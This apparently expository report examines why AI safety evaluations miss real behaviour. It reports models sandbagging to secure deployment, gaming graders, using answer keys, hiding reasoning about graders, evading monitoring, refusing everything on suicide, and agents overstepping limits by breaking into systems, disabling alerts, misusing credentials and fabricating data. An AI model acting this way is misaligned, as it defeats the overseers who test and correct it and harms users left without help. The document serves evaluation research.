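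Testers usually start with an empty memory, so they may miss how stored memories change a model's behavior. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It later said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

Agents have a similar problem, since many keep notes on their work. A coding agent might write down that one set of safety checks always fails for harmless reasons and then skip those checks for months. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that evidence stays current until somebody announces a change. An agent that keeps a memory breaks this assumption, because its behavior can change from one week to the next without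 an update. The researchers reviewed testing methods and did not measure how agents drift, so their work shows that the usual methods could miss the problem but not how large it is.

A system would change more if its weights kept updating after release. The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from the people it talked to. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay beforehand, but users organised to feed it racist material, and the company took it offline within a day. Some of Tay's worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, so it isn't clear how much of its behaviour was learned.

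*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, CodeBot might know far more about hacking because it has worked with security researchers. It might also refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, and a system that learns to satisfy them would gradually learn to give in. And it might learn to recognize tests and behave more carefully during them.

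These are thought experiments, and the Initiative says that the most advanced models do not yet learn this way at scale. The argument about refusals is probably the strongest of the three. A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it knows, and nothing protects them from an update. The damage would also be harder to repair, because a company can delete a harmful document that its system looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights.

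A developer could avoid much of this by collecting lessons from users, updating a copy of the model and testing the copy before anyone uses it, which is roughly how developers update models now. The risk in the Initiative's scenarios comes from skipping the test, which companies might be tempted to do if customers wanted a model that learned from corrections immediately.

### Has the model changed at all?

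Users often say that a model has got worse, and sometimes they are right, as they were about Anthropic's faults. A model can also seem worse because users' questions have changed or because the test is flawed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

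Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had confused behaviour with capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither seemed to be working out whether a number was prime. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood. The study had not checked whether the code was correct without them.

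Chen and colleagues then repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the critics' explanation fits the June result but not the March one. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version no longer following their request to reason step by step. The critics were right that the first figures proved very little about capability, but the model's behaviour had changed. That change would have mattered to anyone who had built a product on the March version, even if a different prompt could have restored the old performance.

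It is even harder to tell what has changed from real conversations. Williams and colleagues looked at weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August 2025 and January 2026. The median variation was greater while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. But for the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, variation was greater between models. Hateful content, for instance, rose from 11.4 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1.

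The researchers warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the system changed even when the model didn't. Users' habits also change over several months. Chance probably plays a part too. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks, and the rate of unsafe responses about self-harm was 5.6 per 100,000. If the weekly figures came from that sample, a typical week would have had about one case or none, and with so few cases the rate can double or drop to zero by chance. The researchers left out weeks with unusually few conversations, but that helps only a little when the behaviour is this rare.

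A developer can tell these explanations apart by keeping some things fixed. If it sends the same prompts to the live system every day and the answers get worse, the system has changed. If those answers stay the same while misbehaviour in real conversations rises, the users have probably changed. If the grading program gives old answers different scores, the problem is in the measurement. Outsiders can do the first check if they can use the same product as the public, but they rarely have the conversations needed for the second.

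### When to test again

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly tied new tests to growth in capability. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever effective computing power (training computation adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the thresholds at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covered significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if those changes meant that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applied.

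None of these rules would clearly have caught the changes to Grok or Claude in the summer of 2025. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, and a few lines in a system prompt or a badly configured server wouldn't normally count as a significant change. That leaves such changes to a company's ordinary engineering checks, which outsiders usually can't see.

A written assessment can also state which models it covers. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report therefore does not apply to Mythos Preview. Stating the coverage is useful because readers can see when they need a new assessment, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone will write one.

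Richard and colleagues would go further and have test results expire on a set date or under a set condition, with a named person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a learning system may drift from its tested state before a new evaluation starts automatically, but admits that nobody has fully developed this idea. A developer would first have to decide how to measure the drift, which is difficult because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

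Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, since companies adjust their systems constantly and some tests take experts weeks. The cases above suggest matching the test to the change. A new system prompt, filter or version of the serving software calls for a quick automatic run of known problem cases on the complete system. New tools, larger token budgets or access to fine-tuning call for new capability tests because they can make a model more capable. If a system has memory, testers should try it with memory built up over months of use.

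Some triggers also have to come from monitoring, because nobody announces a change in users or a hidden fault. OpenAI's weekly figures show how hard it is to set such a trigger. If the rate of some misbehaviour often doubles in an ordinary week, staff would soon ignore an alarm that goes off at every doubling, but a much higher threshold could let a real fault go undetected for weeks.

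## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Sometimes they do, although not always in the direction people expect. Even if testers have exactly the system the public will use, it may detect signs of a test and respond differently because of them.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Recognising a test is different from saying so, and from acting on it. Suppose testers leave a password in a fake company's files to see whether an agent uses it. The agent might recognise the set-up and leave the password alone, as it would in a real company. It might write "this is probably a test" in its reasoning (the working that many models produce before they answer) and then use the password anyway. Or it might recognise the test, write nothing about it, and behave better than usual. The result misleads testers only if recognition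 changes what the model does, and such a change is much harder to measure than recognition itself.

A model does not have to be conscious to behave differently when it recognises a test. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue that the features of a test have become inputs that affect behaviour. They make no claim about what a model experiences.

### Can models tell?

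The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so those tests were easy to recognise. Formatting and synthetic web pages helped the models identify tests, and some models named the exact benchmark. The models also answered "test" too often, so some of their apparent recognition was just a bias towards that answer.

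Newer models are better at recognising tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether it was in a test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional safety tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real users' conversations. The low rate for real conversations shows that the model was not simply classifying everything as a test.

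These figures show what GPT-5.2 can do when asked, so they don't establish that it does the same unprompted or that its answer affects what it does next.

### What recognition does to a measured rate

Let a be the share of cases that the model recognises as tests. Let p(test) be its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and p(real) its rate in all other cases. Then

measured rate = a·p(test) + (1 − a)·p(real)

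Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In real use, it might mistake only 5% of cases for tests, so it would misbehave 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55% of the time. That is about five times the measured rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

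The calculation assumes that recognition is the only difference between the test and real use, but there are usually others. For example, the tasks in a test may be harder or more tempting. Behaviour can also depend on wording that has nothing to do with tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AISI work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which found a gap of 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

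The testers can't work out p(real) from the 1.9% alone, because a model that misbehaves 1.9% of the time everywhere would give the same result. Running more of the same tests doesn't help. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a general version of this with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in real use, and the other shows it half the time in both. If a procedure samples test-like and realistic cases equally and reports only the average, both models score 50%.

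A second test that the model recognises less often would help. Suppose testers make the scenarios more realistic, the model recognises only half of them, and the measured misbehaviour rate rises to 5.5%. Recognition fell by 40 percentage points and misbehaviour rose by 3.6, so extrapolating linearly to zero recognition gives 10%, which is p(real). This works only if the more realistic scenarios are as tempting as the original ones and the testers know how often the model recognised each set.

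Recognition also weakens the bound given by the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is normally 0.03%. But if the model recognised 99% of the trials as tests, only 100 of them directly measured its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is about 3%, which is 100 times higher.

### Reasoning about the grader

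In tabletop games, players are "metagaming" when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the word to models that reason about how they are graded or overseen when this isn't part of the task's scenario. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can metagame in ordinary use without deciding whether it is in a test. A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it might recognise a safety test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but conclude that the grader rewards obedience.

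Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced how this developed in OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training that rewarded it for solving problems, before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends. o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of these tests at the start of the stage and 20.6% at the end, although the stage itself included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general also rose on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

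Some researchers suspect that metagaming helps models get a high reward, so training would keep producing it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* offers some support. Before one short training run, researchers removed every example in which a model mentioned an evaluation. Such mentions still became more common during the run, so the model can't have been copying them from those examples.

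More metagaming didn't reliably mean better behaviour. In one scenario, o3 filled in a private survey about itself and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The written reasoning is also an incomplete record. o3 sometimes referred to graders by odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which the researchers found only through extensive manual review. In a scenario that put o3 under pressure to falsify records, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the problem-solving stage and release, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether o3 learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, which would be a large improvement, or learned to leave its thoughts about the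 grader out of its written reasoning.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review, reports that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test, though its reasoning showed no sign of this. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* looked at 32,000 runs from six models and found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than anything the models wrote about being in a test. The second is one person's correlational study, so it's weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that counting how often models mention being tested is a poor way to estimate how much testing changes their behaviour.

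### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

The best-known evidence comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Scheming here means pretending to go along with people while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI reports that covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

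However, the training also made the models mention tests more often in their reasoning. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being in a test and less common when they added them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

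Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. With the invented rates above, if training raised the share of recognised cases from 50% to 95% and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall from 5.5% to 1.45%, but users would see almost no benefit. OpenAI acknowledges that recognition may have distorted its results, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the roughly 30-fold fall was real. Editing a model's reasoning also has side effects, since the model may react to something it would never have written.

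A model can behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research asked o3 to grade a transcript in which o3 had deliberately done badly on a test, and told it that its developers would not release it if they found out about this. o3 sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had correctly worked out that this was a test of its alignment. Without its written reasoning, the behaviour would have looked like ordinary honesty.

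Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score can make a model look safe to release. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that people could instruct a model to sandbag, or a model could do it on its own, for instance to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

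Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a sandbagging test in which o3 learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. The version of o3 from the end of the problem-solving stage of training sandbagged in 1.7% of runs, and the final version did so in 10.8%. The researchers also ran a version of the test in which a low score would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only when a high score would block deployment, so this reasoning depended on what was at stake as well as on the presence of a test.

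A model may get a low score because it is sandbagging or because it can't do the task. To show that it is sandbagging, testers need evidence that it can do better, such as a higher score on the same questions when doing well has no bad consequences.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's capability score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the style of BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model got around the test using the skill the test was meant to measure.

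### A test that made models look worse

Tests can also make models look worse behaved than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents built on six models behaved in a safety test and in similar moments of real use. During long tasks, the agents came across something like a warning or a restriction, and they succeeded if they responded to it properly. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use.

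Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points between a test of whether agents respected warnings and real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Statements that the models were being evaluated appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. If recognising a test improves behaviour, results should be better in the test than in the real cases.

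The models' success seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 46.1% of all runs. The rate was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they guessed it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a prompt injection will think it is right to ignore the warning.

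Those percentages show only a correlation. A model that understands a situation better may both guess the test's purpose and do the right thing, without the guess affecting its behaviour. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective substantially raised their success rates, and telling them a wrong one substantially lowered them. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its behaviour.

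The experiment is weaker evidence that recognition alone has no effect. In most test runs, the models already said they were being evaluated, so the announcement often added no information. The comparison with real use is also less reliable than the experiment, because the test cases and the real ones matched only approximately and the test may have been harder. Six models from one company are also a small sample. But the gap was in the same direction for all six, and the models with the largest gaps were among those that most often stated a wrong objective.

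I don't see a contradiction here with the Apollo study, and it would be odd to pick one result and throw out the other.

 

The Apollo study dealt with covert actions, and o3 often made remarks like "this looks like a test of alignment", identifying the test's purpose. A model that thinks its honesty is being tested can easily tell that it should act honestly to pass. If it knows only that it is being tested, it has to guess what the grader wants and may guess wrong.

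This complicates even comparisons between models. Suppose two models both succeed 61.3% of the time when they guess the purpose correctly and 22.8% of the time when they guess wrong. If one guesses correctly in 80% of runs and the other in 40%, they will score 53.6% and 38.2%. The first looks much safer, but the whole difference comes from how often each one guesses the purpose correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still treats fixed tests as useful for comparing models, while accepting that recognition can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is.

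Another experiment found worse behaviour under grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but would help if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Nobody would release this model, so the result is little evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that being graded can bring out bad behaviour that is absent elsewhere.

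A model's focus on its score can also cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari says the agents had become focused on solving the evaluation and getting information about it.

### The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's measurements for Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to tell from a model's recognition of a test whether its behaviour changed. In an automated audit of the model, an investigator with tools for reading its internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that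 Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% counts only the transcripts in which the judge saw recognition influence Mythos 5.2's choices, so the model could have recognised many more tests. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. cheema fairly criticises the system card for giving almost no indication of the direction or size of the effect. The audit makes the model look too safe if recognition stopped it from doing something harmful in most of those transcripts, and too dangerous if it took risks because it assumed that nothing was real. The judge also inferred the influence from internal readings, and nobody can confirm such an inference without changing the model's belief and observing how it then behaves.

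The figures allow a rough check on whether more frequent test recognition could explain the fall from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. The check assumes that neither model ever used passwords or files from outside when it recognised a test, and that the audit's recognition rates, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, also applied in the sandbox. Mythos 5.1 would then have used such passwords or files in about 32% of the scenarios it didn't recognise (21% / 0.65). With the same underlying rate, Mythos 5.2 would have had a result of about 18% (0.57 × 32%). To reach 3.1% through recognition alone, it would have had to recognise about 90% of the scenarios.

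On those assumptions, most of the fall reflects a real change in the model. But the audit and the sandbox used different scenarios, and an obviously artificial sandbox might well be easier to recognise. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the recognition figures for the sandbox.

Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from recognising tests. Its document on how Claude should behave says that Claude may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences may be real. This aim is sensible because recognising a test doesn't distort the results if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Showing that a model has achieved this requires the comparison that cheema asks for.

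### What testers can do about it

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues found that replaying real conversations brought the rate at which models recognised a test close to the rate in production. But Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at noticing synthetic data, obstacles that look planted and inconsistent answers from tools. An environment that seemed real to one model may therefore look artificial to the next. Even in a replayed conversation, a model can recognise the test if a simulated tool returns something that doesn't fit.

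Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary use to copy or compare them with. The situations that worry developers most, such as an agent finding a chance to do serious damage, are often rare and dramatic, so a model may suspect a test even when the situation is real. Hsu and Arnesen's figures for real use suggest that models already do this in less dramatic cases.

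Testers can also try to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. They can tell the model what the test is for, edit its reasoning, or "steer" it with an internal signal that suppresses the idea of a test. It is somewhat reassuring if behaviour stays the same across these versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, which suggests that recognising the test had been keeping that rate low. In another model, steering made mentions of tests less common but hardly affected misbehaviour. That model may have behaved the same whether or not it recognised a test, or the steering may have stopped it from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them.

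Steering can also damage a model. If a steered model misbehaves more, it may be showing how it acts outside tests, or it may just have become less competent. Participants in *Igor Ivanov's shortform*, an online discussion, disagreed about how serious this problem is. One proposed controlled experiments. These could add an unrelated signal of the same strength and check whether it causes the same change. Another doubted that such controls would catch every side effect, particularly in the most capable models. That objection is reasonable, but if the unrelated signal caused no such change, damage would still be a much less likely explanation.

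Reading a model's internal activity avoids relying on what it writes. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's tools found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test involving destructive code. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. The contrast suggests that the tool detects something real. However, nobody has a list of the cases a model truly recognised to check the tool against, so it could miss many of them. According to Kumari, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

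Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model until these signs disappear could teach it to hide them while the underlying reasoning continues. They prefer to use models' written reasoning, while it remains readable, to check new detection methods.

Since each method has limits, Anthropic combines several. Help Net Security lists monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from inside the company, external testing and research into the model's internal workings. Hsu and Arnesen plan to track how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and real use. This is probably the most informative measurement, since it doesn't depend on knowing whether the model recognised the test. But a developer can only measure this for a new model after people have started using it.

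## How do evaluators choose their questions, and what do they miss?

Evaluators mostly test for harms that somebody has already described. They can miss a failure that none of their tests covers, even if they run enough trials on the right system and the model behaves as it would in real use.

### Where test questions come from

Many tests start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what help they would need. For instance, a developer might suppose that novices trying to make a biological weapon get stuck on laboratory problems, and so test whether the model can solve those. A threat model can cover a harm that has never happened, but only if someone has imagined it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and other systems. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026)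 say in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that independent evaluators often find things that a developer's own red team misses when it focuses on known threat models.

Evaluators also base questions on past incidents. OpenAI often builds fixed tests around failures it has identified. Its tests for GPT-6.2 covered agents that attack infrastructure outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, much like what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that worked on long tasks and turned the failures it had seen into tests. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. That is a good reason to keep writing such tests, although they cannot prevent the incidents that prompted them.

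Evaluators also take questions from laws and company policies. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has published tests of how well models follow its Model Spec, a document on how they should behave on matters such as conflicting instructions, sensitive topics and honesty. A written rule can lead evaluators to test for something no model has done yet. But people mostly write rules about harms they know of, and OpenAI revises the Model Spec as cases turn up that the document doesn't cover.

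The easiest way to get questions is to reuse an existing benchmark. This lets evaluators compare a new model with older ones, but they also take on the benchmark's gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks.

### Bad measurements and missing questions

Evaluators can test for the right thing but measure it badly, or they can fail to test for it at all. The second failure is harder for a careful reader to detect, because there is no test or score to compare with the evaluators' claims. For example, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and nobody could have learned that from good scores on the tests it did run.

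Some failures are hard to imagine until they happen. A user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. An evaluator checking whether agents follow instructions might have counted this as a success. The agent could also have passed a test of whether agents disable monitoring, if the evaluator had used only scenarios in which the agent had something to hide.

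In a case like that, the evaluators would have needed a different scenario, and better scoring would not have helped. When the measurement is flawed, adding more scenarios of the same kind only makes the misleading score more precise.

### A model that refuses everything

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Anthropic discussed it in a post that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's main example, a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model could score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would give a person in crisis no support and wouldn't direct them to anyone who could help. Anthropic counts that as a failure in itself.

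Suppose evaluators test three models on 100 conversations about suicide. The user asks for dangerous information in 30 of them and wants support or facts in the other 70. Model A refuses all 100. Models B and C withhold the dangerous information and answer the other 70, but only B's answers are good.

| Model | Withholds dangerous information | Answers the other conversations | Answers them well |
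|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| B | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| C | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

All three models get full marks on a test of refusals. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests, which would show that A refuses too often. To tell B from C, someone who can recognize a good answer has to read the answers, or check that an automated grader agrees with experts. Even B's 30 correct refusals need reading, because a user who asks for dangerous information may be the one who most needs help.

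At least one real chatbot has behaved much like model A. In August 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude responded to 30 questions about suicide. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists had helped them rank the questions by risk. The Independent's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* reports that all three regularly refused the six riskiest questions. Gemini was the least likely to answer any question, even about basic statistics, so it would probably have looked safest on a count of refusals. ChatGPT consistently answered some questions about the lethality of different methods, which the lead author thought it should have treated as a warning sign. The researchers didn't rate the quality of the answers, so they couldn't have distinguished B from C either.

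Anthropic has a commercial reason to argue against refusals, since customers dislike them, but the RAND results suggest that the problem is real.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can have the same weakness. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that a model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed. The altered protocol contains the error, but the user may not have mentioned what went wrong. The format of the question also matters. For example, many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list of four cities.

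A model that can do a task alone may still be little help to a person doing it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it's poor evidence about current ones, but it shows that evaluators have to measure separately how much a model helps people.

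### How common weak tests are

Bean and colleagues looked for problems like these in academic research. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

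For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the property it tests, the task, the scoring rule and the claims its makers based on the results. GSM8K, for instance, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

Almost all the papers had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended property, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

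Evaluators often chose questions for convenience. In 12.3% of cases, they took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, they took some of their questions from such data. This can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME questions therefore doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

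The exact percentages are uncertain because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. The review covers published academic benchmarks, and only 8.1% of those concerned alignment. Developers' private safety tests could be better or worse, but outsiders have much less chance of finding out.

### Failures that build up over a conversation

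In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days, people who talked to it at length reported that it became hostile. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that Bing could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company also said it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. It then limited conversations to five turns. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so even a random sample of real conversations would have included few of that length.

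A single-prompt test covers only the first turn of a conversation. The model's later responses also depend on everything it and the user have already written, including any small concessions it has made. As Anthropic notes in its November post, people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may respond well to the first message but badly by the fifth.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each turn of a conversation. A single-prompt test would correctly measure 0.1%, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 turns is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If the chance per turn doubles after every 20 turns, from 0.1% in the first 20 to 1.6% in the last 20, the risk over the whole conversation rises to about 46%, but the single-prompt test would still measure 0.1%.

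Long conversations are also harder to sample. If a user could plausibly reply in ten ways at each turn, five replies would allow 100,000 possible conversations. A fixed script doesn't solve this, because the user's next message should depend on the model's last answer. Evaluators therefore often have another model play the user, which costs little but makes the result depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

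On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that broke its rules. That day, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had coached their son towards suicide. OpenAI denies that its chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves.

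Researchers now test much longer conversations. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes an April 2026 preprint from the City University of New York and King's College London, in which a simulated user named Lee talked to five models over 116 turns. Lee began by casually wondering whether the world was a simulation and gradually became delusional. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast reinforced the delusions, and Grok encouraged suicide. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant identified the crisis and responded safely. A test with one simulated user can't measure how common such failures are, but the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 suggests developers can fix much of this problem once they know about it.

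A larger study by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI oversight, had more mixed results. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations across 77 model variants. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, current chatbots almost never explicitly encouraged suicide, but they frequently agreed to write fiction or play roles involving the user's own death. Developers seem to have fixed the explicit encouragement but missed the closely related problem of fiction and role-play.

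Agents that work for hours can cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. OpenAI now monitors the whole series and argues that tests should be as long as real tasks.

### Searching without a fixed question

In automated auditing, one AI model searches for failures in another. The auditing model gets a general instruction, invents a situation, and plays the user, often simulating the tools too. It reads each response and decides what to try next, such as adding pressure or returning to an earlier point in the conversation. A third model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, a tool of this kind, in October 2025.

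HeadTopics reports that OpenAI's auditing agents have found models using someone else's login details to finish a task, removing checks that held up their work, and making up substitute data without telling the user. A fixed test might have covered any one of these behaviors, but the auditors could follow up on whatever looked promising.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long task in a real or realistic setting and people study in detail what it did. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to intervene once, for an avoidable reason, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

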